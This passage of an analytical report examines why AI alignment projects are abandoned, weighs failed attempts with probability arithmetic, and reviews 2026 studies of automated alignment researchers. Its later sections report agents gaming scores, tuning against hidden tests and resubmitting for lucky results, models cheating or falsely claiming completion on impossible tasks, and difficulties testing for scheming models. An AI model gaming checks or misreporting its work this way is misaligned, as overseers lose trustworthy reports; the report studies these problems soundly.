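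The compute promise changed as well. In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported. This is partly supported by the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Counting all safety work towards the 20 percent makes the promise much easier to keep. US senators had blurred the same distinction when they asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* about 20 percent for "research on AI safety".

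The team closed in May 2024, but work on its approach continued. According to Longterm Wiki, Leike joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic to continue his alignment research, particularly on helping people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 also come from Anthropic. OpenAI may still pursue the goal of aligned superintelligence, but it closed the group it had called its chief research bet on reaching that goal within four years.

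OpenAI later closed another team in a similar way. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group the company created in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader its "chief futurist". The mission predated the team, so closing the team did not by itself end the mission. At MIRI, by contrast, the organisation survived while its approach changed several times.

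### One researcher's failed projects

Most abandoned projects are much smaller and end without an announcement. The pseudonymous researcher Boris the Brave (2025) described three of his own in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*. He had taken a sabbatical to learn about AI safety, and he listed only the projects he thought were still instructive.

One researcher studied how language models multiply. Earlier work had found that a model represents numbers partly as angles, like positions on a clock face, which helps it add. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so he asked whether models multiply by applying the same method to logarithms. He found a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracked a number's logarithm, but interfering with it had no significant effect, and he found no sign of the angles. He then thought of reasons why models probably multiply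 some other way, for example because networks of this type cannot easily calculate logarithms. The negative result was small, but he had an argument to explain it, and more time or money would probably not have changed his mind.

In another case, he trained a small network to memorise random true-or-false facts, hoping to learn why it is so hard to work out how language models store knowledge. Neel Nanda had warned him that the problem was "cursed". The network could store about two facts per parameter, which he later learned was a standard result. He also found a mathematical description of what the network learned, but it led to nothing conclusive. He suspected that the network relies on coincidences in the random facts, which would leave no meaningful pattern to find. He judged the result too small for a full write-up, though a stronger theorem about his description might have kept him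 going.

He also tried ITDA, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that is much easier to train. He reduced its reconstruction error by 10 percent, but could not convince himself that the patterns it found were good enough to justify more time, "particularly as I had several other things on at the time". He might have kept going if the patterns had been better or if he had been less busy. Other people continued with the method, and one reader mentioned a newly published paper that compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders in image-generating models.

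The same reader objected to the word "failed" because each project had notes and code, which most failed projects never get. He wanted to read about the ones that ended earlier. After such complaints, Boris the Brave switched to "minor" in *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*, which describes more work he left unfinished.

People often write an instruction in capital letters to make an AI system pay more attention to it. One researcher wanted finer control, so he tried to find the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to capitals and add it to chosen words at any strength. Early results were promising, but in a more advanced model any such change made the model give those words less weight. Learning the direction from examples worked no better. He still calls the idea plausible and thinks someone would have to search longer for the right way to apply it, though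 an outsider who saw only his results might well have given up on it.

He also wanted to give AI systems the Myers-Briggs personality test. The scoring rules were not free, and he did not want to spend time hunting for them, so he used silly online quizzes instead. To his annoyance, his post about the result, "Claude is a Ravenclaw", became his most popular on the forum LessWrong. A free copy of the scoring rules would have removed this small obstacle.

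### Reasons that hide other reasons

People who stop work for several reasons often publish only one of them. A statement that an approach was unpromising may leave out a shortage, such as a lack of time. In its newsletter, MIRI cited slow progress but not the deadline that made that progress too slow. MIRI's leaders might have kept going at the same pace if they had believed that AGI was fifty years away.

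Researchers who say they dropped a project for lack of time or other resources may also have doubted its promise. Boris the Brave stopped working on ITDA because he had other commitments, but also because he doubted the quality of its patterns. If he had mentioned only the commitments, readers would not have learned about his doubts. When someone reports having no time for a project, it helps to know what they did instead.

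The same question applies to Superalignment, where executives refused Leike's team the compute it needed. They may have thought that the approach was weak, that the danger was distant or that new products mattered more. Kahn received no reply from the two executives his sources named. Altman told the *New Yorker* years later, according to Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". That suggests some doubt about the approach, but the remark came too late and is too vague to explain particular refusals. Even if a shortage of chips ended the team's work, a group with more chips might face the same doubts from its own managers.

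People who left may also have been unable to speak freely. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change the terms. Kahn's sources still spoke anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. The silence of other former members therefore does not show that they agreed with either side.

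Boris the Brave was under no such pressure, but his list was still incomplete. When the reader asked why he seemed to work alone, he replied that he had struggled to find collaborators and that scheduling conflicts had kept him out of the projects he tried to join. He added that he had started all his projects just to learn, so he had not worried much about producing serious results. He had mentioned neither point when explaining why he stopped, though a collaborator might have helped with the patterns he couldn't judge or the theorem he couldn't find.

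## How much a given-up attempt tells us, and when to try again

When someone works alone on an idea for a few weeks and then drops it, as Boris the Brave did several times, we should think a little less of the idea. How much less depends mainly on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the idea was sound.

### How strong the attempt was

Suppose 30 of 100 untested approaches can work but nobody knows which, so each has a 30 percent chance of being workable. A separate group tries each one. With the time and money it has, a group with a workable approach has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and a group with an unworkable approach has none. On average, three groups succeed and 97 give up. Of those 97, 27 had a workable approach, so an abandoned approach still has about a 28 percent chance of being workable.

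Now suppose the groups have enough time, skill and computing power to succeed 80 percent of the time with a workable approach. Then 24 groups succeed and 76 stop. Only six of those 76 had a workable approach, so the chance that an abandoned approach was workable falls to about 8 percent.

We can call the 10 percent or 80 percent the *strength* of the attempt. If *p* is the starting probability and *s* is the strength, the probability that the approach can work after an attempt stops without success is

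*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

The calendar group lost its grant while still preparing its data, so its attempt had a strength close to zero and its approach stays at about 30 percent. The strength of most real attempts is hard to estimate, because the people who stopped don't know what a workable version would have needed. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's 2017 programme suffered from bad execution, a hard subject or a flawed theory, and the attempt's strength would be different in each case.

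When a researcher stops because an idea looks hopeless, that is some extra evidence against the idea. Suppose she would give up on nine in ten unworkable approaches but only four in ten workable ones. Out of our 100 approaches, she gives up on 63 that can't work and 12 that can, so an approach she has given up on has a 16 percent chance of being workable. Her hunch counts for more than a weak attempt if she is this good at telling the two apart, but few researchers have a measured record of that.

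### Ten groups with one blind spot

If ten groups each make an attempt with a strength of 10 percent, the chance that all ten miss a workable approach is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The probability that the approach can work falls from 30 to 13 percent. About fifteen such attempts would match a single attempt with a strength of 80 percent.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all ten groups learned to set up the problem in the same way, and that this way suits only one workable approach in ten. Then all ten groups succeed if it suits the approach and all fail if it doesn't. Ten failures are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 28 percent however many more groups try.

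Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared blind spot hides the solution from every group, and that otherwise each group independently has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Each group still succeeds with a workable approach one time in ten. After ten failures, the probability that the approach is workable is 19 percent, and further failures by similar groups cannot bring it below about 18 percent.

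| What people tried without success | Chance of missing a workable approach | Probability that it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 30% |
| One weak attempt (strength 10%) | 90% | 28% |
| One strong attempt (strength 80%) | 20% | 8% |
| Ten independent weak attempts | 35% | 13% |
| Ten weak attempts that partly share a blind spot | 55% | 19% |
| Ten weak attempts that fully share a blind spot | 90% | 28% |

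So "many people have tried this" is a good reason for pessimism only if those people tried different things.

### What remains after a proof

If a proof is correct and its premises hold, every attempt has a strength of zero, because there is no solution to find. The approach can work only if the proof contains an error or doesn't fit the case. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an error and a 4 percent chance of a bad fit. Then there is about a 5 percent chance that the theorem gives us no information, in which case the approach has its original 30 percent chance of working. Its overall chance is about 1.5 percent.

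We usually have more doubt about whether a proof applies than about its mathematics. The dispute over the harm-checker theorem, for instance, is only about whether it applies. If there is a 40 percent chance that a proof doesn't apply, the approach still has a 12 percent chance of working, which is higher than its chance after one strong failed attempt. In this example, a proof should discourage us more than a strong failed attempt only if the chance that it doesn't apply is below about a quarter.

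### When the grounds lapse

Suppose the calendar group could afford five experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of finding a workable design if one exists. Its attempt had a strength of about 10 percent. A few years later the same money buys eighty experiments, which brings the strength to about 80 percent if the experiments are independent. The failed attempt left a 28 percent chance that the approach can work, and cheaper experiments don't change that. But they raise the chance that a new attempt succeeds from less than 3 percent to about 22 percent, which makes the approach much more worth trying.

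The same fall in price does nothing for an approach that a theorem rules out, because the theorem's premises don't change with the budget.

Some attempts are also given up for lack of time, and waiting makes that reason stronger. MIRI's leaders thought their research was too slow for the time left before AGI. That reason stops applying only if AGI turns out to be further away than they thought or research gets faster.

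The shortage of research labour now has the best evidence of change, because AI systems have begun to do some of the work.

### Agents at four dollars an hour

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures that public tests already measure. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and *sycophancy*, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five other agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a way to train a small open model, described it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

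The score was the share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests so that a method had to improve the result on every one to score above zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

In an earlier version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

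For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The team implemented their 30 ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training of the small models, while the people were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, and one person working for eight hours cost $1,200.

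The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted one idea each, with a few exceptions, and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure, and only their best score counted, which is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

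The study supports the claim that many quick attempts beat one expert guess more strongly than the claim that agents have better ideas than experts. That is still useful to someone deciding whether to reopen an abandoned project, since many such projects ended after one or two guesses.

Chen and colleagues also gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for so little work, although it covers only the failures the team measured.

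The tests are proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A method may also have harmed abilities other than the three the team measured. The later version of the report has a more modest title, which drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures.

### How many attempts were they?

The agents made 221 attempts at sycophancy and closed only 26 percent of the gap. These attempts give us a lot of evidence about one family of methods but little about the rest, because 98 percent of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy across all runs used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used variants of a different technique.

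Agents from different companies may share blind spots too. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover, from start to finish, scientific results that people have already found, so every task is possible. Yet the agents tended to do badly on the same tasks. Across 28 pairs of agents, the median correlation between their scores was 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. Some tasks are harder than others, which would produce a correlation even among independent researchers. Still, if one agent fails at a possible task, we should expect other agents to fail at it too. Even the best agents were far from reliable, so their failures at open-ended research are weak evidence that a goal is unreachable.

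Researchers can push agents toward more varied methods. Chen and colleagues ran two searches that accepted only methods another model rated as sufficiently novel. These searches matched or beat the ordinary ones on the scored tests. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

An experiment from earlier in 2026 found a larger benefit from variety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem, and Jan Leike took part in both efforts. On that team's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

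Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. The group improved faster and ended higher when each agent started with a different broad direction than when all nine chose their own and soon crowded into a few.

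In the August study, giving five agents different human ideas made no difference. This may be because researchers had already published good methods for most of the ten failures, so the agents' first choices were sound. Starting points may matter more on less explored problems, and abandoned work is more likely to involve those.

Wen and colleagues also report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They don't give a count, but this is a reason to put less weight on a researcher's private judgement that a direction is unpromising, at least where an experiment takes only a couple of hours. Directions that relied on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed. The team thinks the models may have been too small for these methods, so the directions may be worth trying again with larger models.

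The team also tried one of the agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training tools. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what the larger model knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking. By the arithmetic above, this was a weak attempt and should hardly lower confidence in the method.

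The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct. In the August study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

### Work that nobody can score

The calculations so far assume that we can recognise success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that in alignment research we often can't. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as one reason for choosing failures with ready-made tests.

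They are concerned with *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success, and especially with those that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one. Another is deciding which lines of research deserve more effort, including which to reopen. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for, and they can write far more than anyone has time to check.

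An agent that reopens an unworkable approach has an impossible task, and current models handle those badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Suppose agents falsely claimed success on 29 percent of our 70 unworkable approaches, and no reviewer could tell. About 20 of those approaches would be reported as successes, along with 24 of the 30 workable ones after a strong attempt. Only 54 percent of the reported successes would then be real. If a good test let through just 2 percent of the unworkable approaches, 94 percent would be. Cheap labour is worth much more where cheap and trustworthy tests exist.

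Combining results is harder still. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, and nobody has noticed. To add numbers to their example, suppose that an innocent model always passes the test in each paper, that a scheming model has an even chance of passing, and that we initially consider the two kinds equally likely. Ten independent passes would reduce the chance that the model is scheming to about one in a thousand. But if the shared theory means that a scheming model passes either every test or none, ten passes would reduce the chance only to one in three.

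Agents that run on the same model and learned from the same data are likely to share blind spots and assumptions. As with the ten groups, a shared blind spot can make us give up on a workable approach too soon. We may also trust a dangerous model too soon because of a shared assumption.

The paper argues that agents' mistakes will be harder to find than people's, though it doesn't measure this, and people make the same kinds of mistake. The way agents crowd into one technique gives the claim some support, but crowding is easy to see when a program can sort the methods into families, and a shared assumption may not be. The harm a mistake does also depends on how the result is used. Someone who believes an agent's false report that it has revived an old method may waste a month on it, while a company that relies on the report to release a model may learn of the mistake only after the harm is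 done.

### What to reopen first

Anyone persuaded by the August results would start with projects that stopped for lack of people or hardware and that have a numerical score and short experiments. Sparse autoencoders are a good candidate, since agents could try to raise the share of known components that the autoencoders recover from artificial data. Another would be to retry the directions that failed in the weak-teacher experiment, using larger models. Boris the Brave's work on ITDA fits less well, because he stopped partly over doubts about the quality of its patterns, which is a fuzzy judgement.

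Bowkis and colleagues would focus on ways to judge fuzzy work and to combine evidence whose errors may be linked. They cite two older proposals that discussed linked errors, Paul Christiano's "learning the prior" from 2020 and "learning the smooth prior" by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues from 2022, which are natural places to start again. They also suggest testing agents on research problems solved after the agents' training cutoff, so that reviewers have answers that weren't in the training data. These tests would also help estimate how strong an agent's attempts are, and so how much its failures should count.

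Another way to set priorities is to separate empirical from conceptual research. *Empirical* research makes predictions that experiments can check. In *conceptual* research, neither experiments nor formal proofs are available, so people can only think and argue, as in much of philosophy. The division depends on how we can check an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity required a great conceptual leap, but it counts as empirical because experiments could test its predictions.

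On this view, agents should take up empirical work first, because people have a fairly good record of judging it, and then use the results to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Debate would be among the first topics, because cheap labour could allow experiments large enough to detect obfuscated arguments. This order seems sensible, since it also produces some of the tools that Bowkis and colleagues want. The risk is that agents quickly do the work that is easy to score while the harder work falls further behind.

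MIRI's 2017 programme would be among the last attempts to retry, even though its failure is weak evidence against it. Faster research might remove its leaders' objection that progress was too slow, but a new attempt would be hard to score because abstract arguments would still be the main way to judge progress. Agents that restarted the programme would also lack most of its earlier results, which MIRI never published, and this may hurt their performance. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though a single run is only suggestive.

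## How a record can show which kind of dead end it describes

Agents that begin with a literature survey, as those of Chen and colleagues did, inherit its mistakes about earlier attempts, and so do people. To judge whether an approach is worth another try, a newcomer needs to know whether work on it stopped because of a proof, a strong experiment or a lost grant, but summaries tend to leave out the reason.

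### How a summary loses its conditions

Repeated summaries can make a negative result look like a proof of impossibility without anyone lying. Suppose the calendar group wrote that its assistant, trained on six months of calendars from forty managers, scored no better than a rule that repeated last week. One summary shortens this to "assistants trained on calendars scored no better than a simple rule", omitting the forty managers. The next puts it in the present tense, as though it held everywhere. Another advises researchers not to learn people's wishes from calendars.

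Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted these three changes. They had ten language models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals, and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than its original. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. The three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly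 from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether a broader conclusion was justified, and changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" may do no harm. Losing the narrower wording matters more for a dead end, because phrases like "with these forty managers" or "if the observer assumes nothing about her planning" show which kind it is.

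Current language models have a related fault, in that they often make unstudied questions sound partly studied. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers made this clear. The rest made the questions sound partly studied, and models overstated what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between what they judged and what they reported. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to judge better and to have larger gaps. The error runs mostly in one direction. When models received papers that answered a question, they recognised it as studied in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers. Someone looking for neglected work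 would therefore be told too often that others had already covered it.

People also make one another's claims sound more certain, often over many steps. In 1980, two researchers published a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. Leung and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 later publications that cited it. About 72 percent used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and about 81 percent did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced 675 citations among 242 papers about a claim that a protein damages muscle in people with a rare disease. Authors largely ignored papers that weakened the claim, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact.

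Both examples come from medicine, and this report has no comparable count for alignment. But in one citation, researchers who knew the subject well did not present Conjecture 9, on preferences and simplicity, as a conjecture.

### Logs that mislead their readers

Readers can get the wrong impression even from a complete log. Arcadia Impact, which runs automated alignment research and studies the logs, found in 2026 that its own researchers often did. In each run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred reports, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scores the reports, and the scores go on a leaderboard.

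In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then examined copies of the agents' conversations from the middle of the run, in which it had asked each agent its goal. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another was tuning its method directly against the hidden test. A third had decided the test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky score.

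The researcher made the opposite mistake about a run in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post. Language models judged the post, and the agents soon found that the same text could get very different scores, so they kept resubmitting it. The researcher dismissed the run as a failure, but the same kind of check showed that some agents had done real work for a while, including one that collected and analysed posts from the Alignment Forum after a restart.

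Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who already have an idea of how a run went will ask an AI system to search the log for what they expect. The agents' language gets harder to follow as a run goes on, which makes this worse. One late submission had the description "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The evidence comes from a few runs at one organisation, and the check depends on agents answering honestly. Still, it is enough to show that saving everything from a run does not by itself produce a record of what happened.

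A very short log can record failures without preventing similar ones. The blog post *Negative Result Repository* describes a session in which a language model ran 21 experiments on a small image-recognition network, and 18 of them failed. The log had one row per experiment, with a code version, a score, a status and a sentence. The model raised the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, four separate times and tried three ways of enlarging the network. None of these changes worked. The failures were all in the log, but the model kept proposing the same kinds of change.

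The blogger's remedy is a program that compares each new proposal with past failures and labels it "proceed", "caution" or "avoid". It labels another increase in the learning rate "avoid", which is reasonable after four failures in that set-up. But it also labels adding residual connections "avoid", with a 0 percent chance of success, because the one earlier attempt had crashed. Residual connections, which let a signal skip over layers, are a standard part of many successful image networks. The crash showed only that a program had broken, and Wang's form for failure records would have kept that separate from a failure of the method. So a tidy record can also confuse the kinds of dead end, and an exact percentage can make the mistake look certain.

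### How existing records mark stopped work

The best-known attempt to track the whole alignment field is the annual "shallow review". The reviewers began the series in 2023, complaining that researchers had almost no common knowledge of which work had been abandoned and why, or which had only been renamed. They have since kept a list of work known to be inactive, which they call the Graveyard.

In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the Graveyard holds very different things side by side:

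- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford that had closed;
- MIRI's work on agent foundations, with a remark that some of its researchers continued elsewhere;
- fourteen people who had left OpenAI;
- the Krueger Lab in Cambridge, although the review's list of live work includes the Krueger Lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal;
- "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'".

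A line of work can continue after the institute, person, address or name attached to it disappears. Most entries in the Graveyard are not failed ideas, but a reader can't tell this from the list because it gives no reasons.

The Superalignment entry started an argument in the comments. One reader asked whether the team itself had ended, not just its name, since the press had reported that the team was dissolved and its leaders had left. A contributor to the review replied that the agenda continued under another OpenAI team and elsewhere in the field. They soon agreed that the agenda had outlasted the team. Separate entries for the approach and the group would have made the exchange unnecessary.

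By the 2025 edition, the Graveyard had shrunk to two items: half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and a line of work on the science of testing models, with a pointer suggesting an exception to the second. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* separately lists three organisations that had published nothing relevant that year but were otherwise active. The separation is useful because publishing nothing is weak evidence that work has stopped. Neither list gives reasons. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the reviewers checked most of these cases with people involved to find output they had missed, and they could have asked in the same message why the work stopped.

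The reviewers use only public information, spend about two hours on each entry, and warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against either. One commenter found that the section on his own group listed three papers under titles that did not exist, though the links led to real work, and a critique whose link was dead. He suspected a language model had invented them and could not say how many other sections had the same fault. The reviewers say they limited their models to simple tasks and watched the results closely.

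ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, records what the Graveyard does not. It distinguishes trials that stopped for good from those that are suspended and may resume, and from those withdrawn before enrolling anybody. For all three, it has a 250-character field called "Why Study Stopped". In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024), Razuvayevskaya and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons given for 28,561 stopped trials. They found that trials without strong genetic evidence for the treatment were more likely to stop because the drug didn't work. The people who filled in the field were not looking at that evidence, so the link suggests that the stated reasons are, on the whole, informative. The register lets a researcher quickly see when a trial closed for lack of patients rather than because the drug failed.

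The field has weaknesses too. The sponsor writes the reason, nobody independent confirms it, and "business decision" is an acceptable answer.

The Equational Theories Project in mathematics shows what a stricter record looks like. Terence Tao and volunteers began it in 2024 to find out, for every pair among 4,694 simple laws about combining two things, whether the first law implies the second. That makes about 22 million questions. One is whether an operation that gives the same result in either order must also give the same result however we group three things. Rock, paper, scissors shows that it need not. The winner of two throws doesn't depend on their order, but the winner of three can depend on which two meet first. If rock meets paper first and the winner meets scissors, scissors wins, while if paper meets scissors first and the winner meets rock, rock wins.

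The project kept "proved", "refuted", "conjectured" and "unknown" apart, and it counted a claim as settled only after the proof checker Lean had verified it. Few alignment goals are formal enough for Lean, so alignment records can't copy this check. They can still mark open questions as open instead of leaving them blank, and label believed claims separately from proved ones.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter reporting for alignment research. Its eight principles include reporting failed and null results, matching the strength of a claim to its evidence, labeling conjectures, and keeping a register of uncertainties. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). All eight got 0 for full reporting, which covers failures, funding, and the history of the data, and for a structured account of uncertainty.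 In a separate sample of ten papers, though, nine included a prose discussion of their limitations.

Navaie did most of the scoring alone, did not pick the eight papers at random, and calls the scheme a proposal that still needs validation. Still, the two results are consistent. Alignment researchers do write down their conditions, but in paragraphs near the end of a paper, where people summarizing it can easily leave them out.

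None of the eight principles asks why a line of work stopped. They are rules for claims, and an abandoned project often makes none.

### The entries a record needs

A usable record first lists the goal and the approach separately, because the same approach can be hopeless for one goal and routine for another. It then classifies the dead end as an impossibility result, a counterexample, a negative result, an abandoned attempt, or "open", for a claim that somebody believes but nobody has shown. These entries alone would have let The Graveyard distinguish an idea that failed from a lab that moved.

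The record should then state the conditions. For a theorem these are its premises, and for an experiment they are the model, the data, the comparison and the measure of success. Summaries drop the conditions first, so they should appear next to the kind of dead end, where someone copying the label would have to delete them on purpose. They also show how widely the result applies. A higher learning rate that failed with one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, may work with another.

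The effort entry lets a reader estimate how strong an attempt was. It should list the people, time, money and computing power used, and describe how much the tries differed. Arcadia Impact reran two of its tasks and found that the new agents settled on much the same strategies and the same faults, so two hundred submissions from one such run are closer to a few independent attempts.

A record needs a separate entry for the grounds for stopping, since a group with a weak negative result may have stopped only because its grant ended. The reopening condition then follows from the grounds and the conditions together. Smith and colleagues stated their reopening condition in a sentence or two when they moved away from sparse autoencoders.

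Finally, a record needs a date and the name of whoever vouches for it. How much trust a label deserves depends on whether it comes from the people who did the work, a journalist's sources or a reviewer with only two hours.

The record has no field for a recommendation such as "avoid." When a summary added that kind of statement to a plain finding, Peters and Chin-Yee counted it as a broadening of the finding. Whether to avoid an approach also depends on the reader's goal and budget, which the writer can't know.

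Fixed entries may help machine readers as well as people. Zyskind replaced the models' ordinary answers with a fixed form, built from each model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. The share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly reported an open question as open rose from 8 to 95 percent, and all six systems improved. This worked because the models' judgements were already good. A form can keep a writer from obscuring what is known, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody recorded.

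### Five cases filled in

The table applies these entries to five cases from earlier sections. Theorem 1 and Conjecture 9 have separate columns, although both come from the same paper by Armstrong and Mindermann.

| Entry | No free lunch | Theorem 1 | Conjecture 9 | Sparse autoencoders | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Predict unseen cases better than any other method, whatever the world is like | Find out what a person wants | Find out what a person wants | Detect harmful intent in prompts, including new jailbreaks | Align superintelligence within four years |
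| Approach | Any method that learns from data alone | Infer her reward function from her behaviour, with no view of how she plans | Choose the simplest planner and reward function that fit her behaviour | Classifiers that read a few of the autoencoder's latents | Build a trustworthy automated researcher, then scale it up |
| Kind | Impossibility result | Impossibility result | Open; a conjecture with supporting arguments | Negative result | Abandoned attempt |
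| Premises or conditions | All possible targets count equally; only unseen inputs score | The observer knows her whole policy and allows any planner | A "reasonable" programming language; no formal definition of a reasonable pair | Gemma 2 9B, one layer, 4,046 training prompts, against a linear probe | Few; the team tested weak models supervising stronger ones |
| Effort | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Three informal arguments; no attempt at a proof | One task, with and without extra training on chat data | About ten months; some 25 people at the end; far less computing power than promised |
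| Grounds for stopping | None; work on general methods continued | None; researchers added assumptions | None; the question is still open | This result, other groups' failures and known defects | Disputed: lack of computing power and support, or a reorganisation |
| Reopening condition | Some patterns are likelier than others, as in real data | An assumption about her planning, or a look inside the procedure that produces her behaviour | A proof, or a simple rule that finds people's biases | An important, tractable use, or progress on the core defects | Computing power and managers who want the work; partly met elsewhere |
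| Date and source | 1996, Wolpert | 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann | 2017, Armstrong and Mindermann | 2025, Smith and colleagues | May 2024, Leike, OpenAI and Kahn's sources |

Three of the columns have no entry under "grounds for stopping" because each theorem rules out one exact goal, and researchers moved to a related one. A theorem becomes a dead end in the ordinary sense only when someone cites it against that related goal, and the goal entry makes this easier to notice.

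"Makes no difference" under effort is the quickest sign of a proof. In the other three cases, more effort could change the answer, though Conjecture 9 would need work by mathematicians, not more data about people. A record should cover one claim rather than one publication, because a survey that cited the paper as a whole would give both of the paper's columns the same label.

The column on sparse autoencoders depends heavily on how narrowly its writer states the goal. If the top row read "understand what a model is thinking", the same experiment would show very little. The Superalignment column is the least certain because its effort entry relies partly on anonymous sources and its grounds entry has two versions.

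### What a record costs

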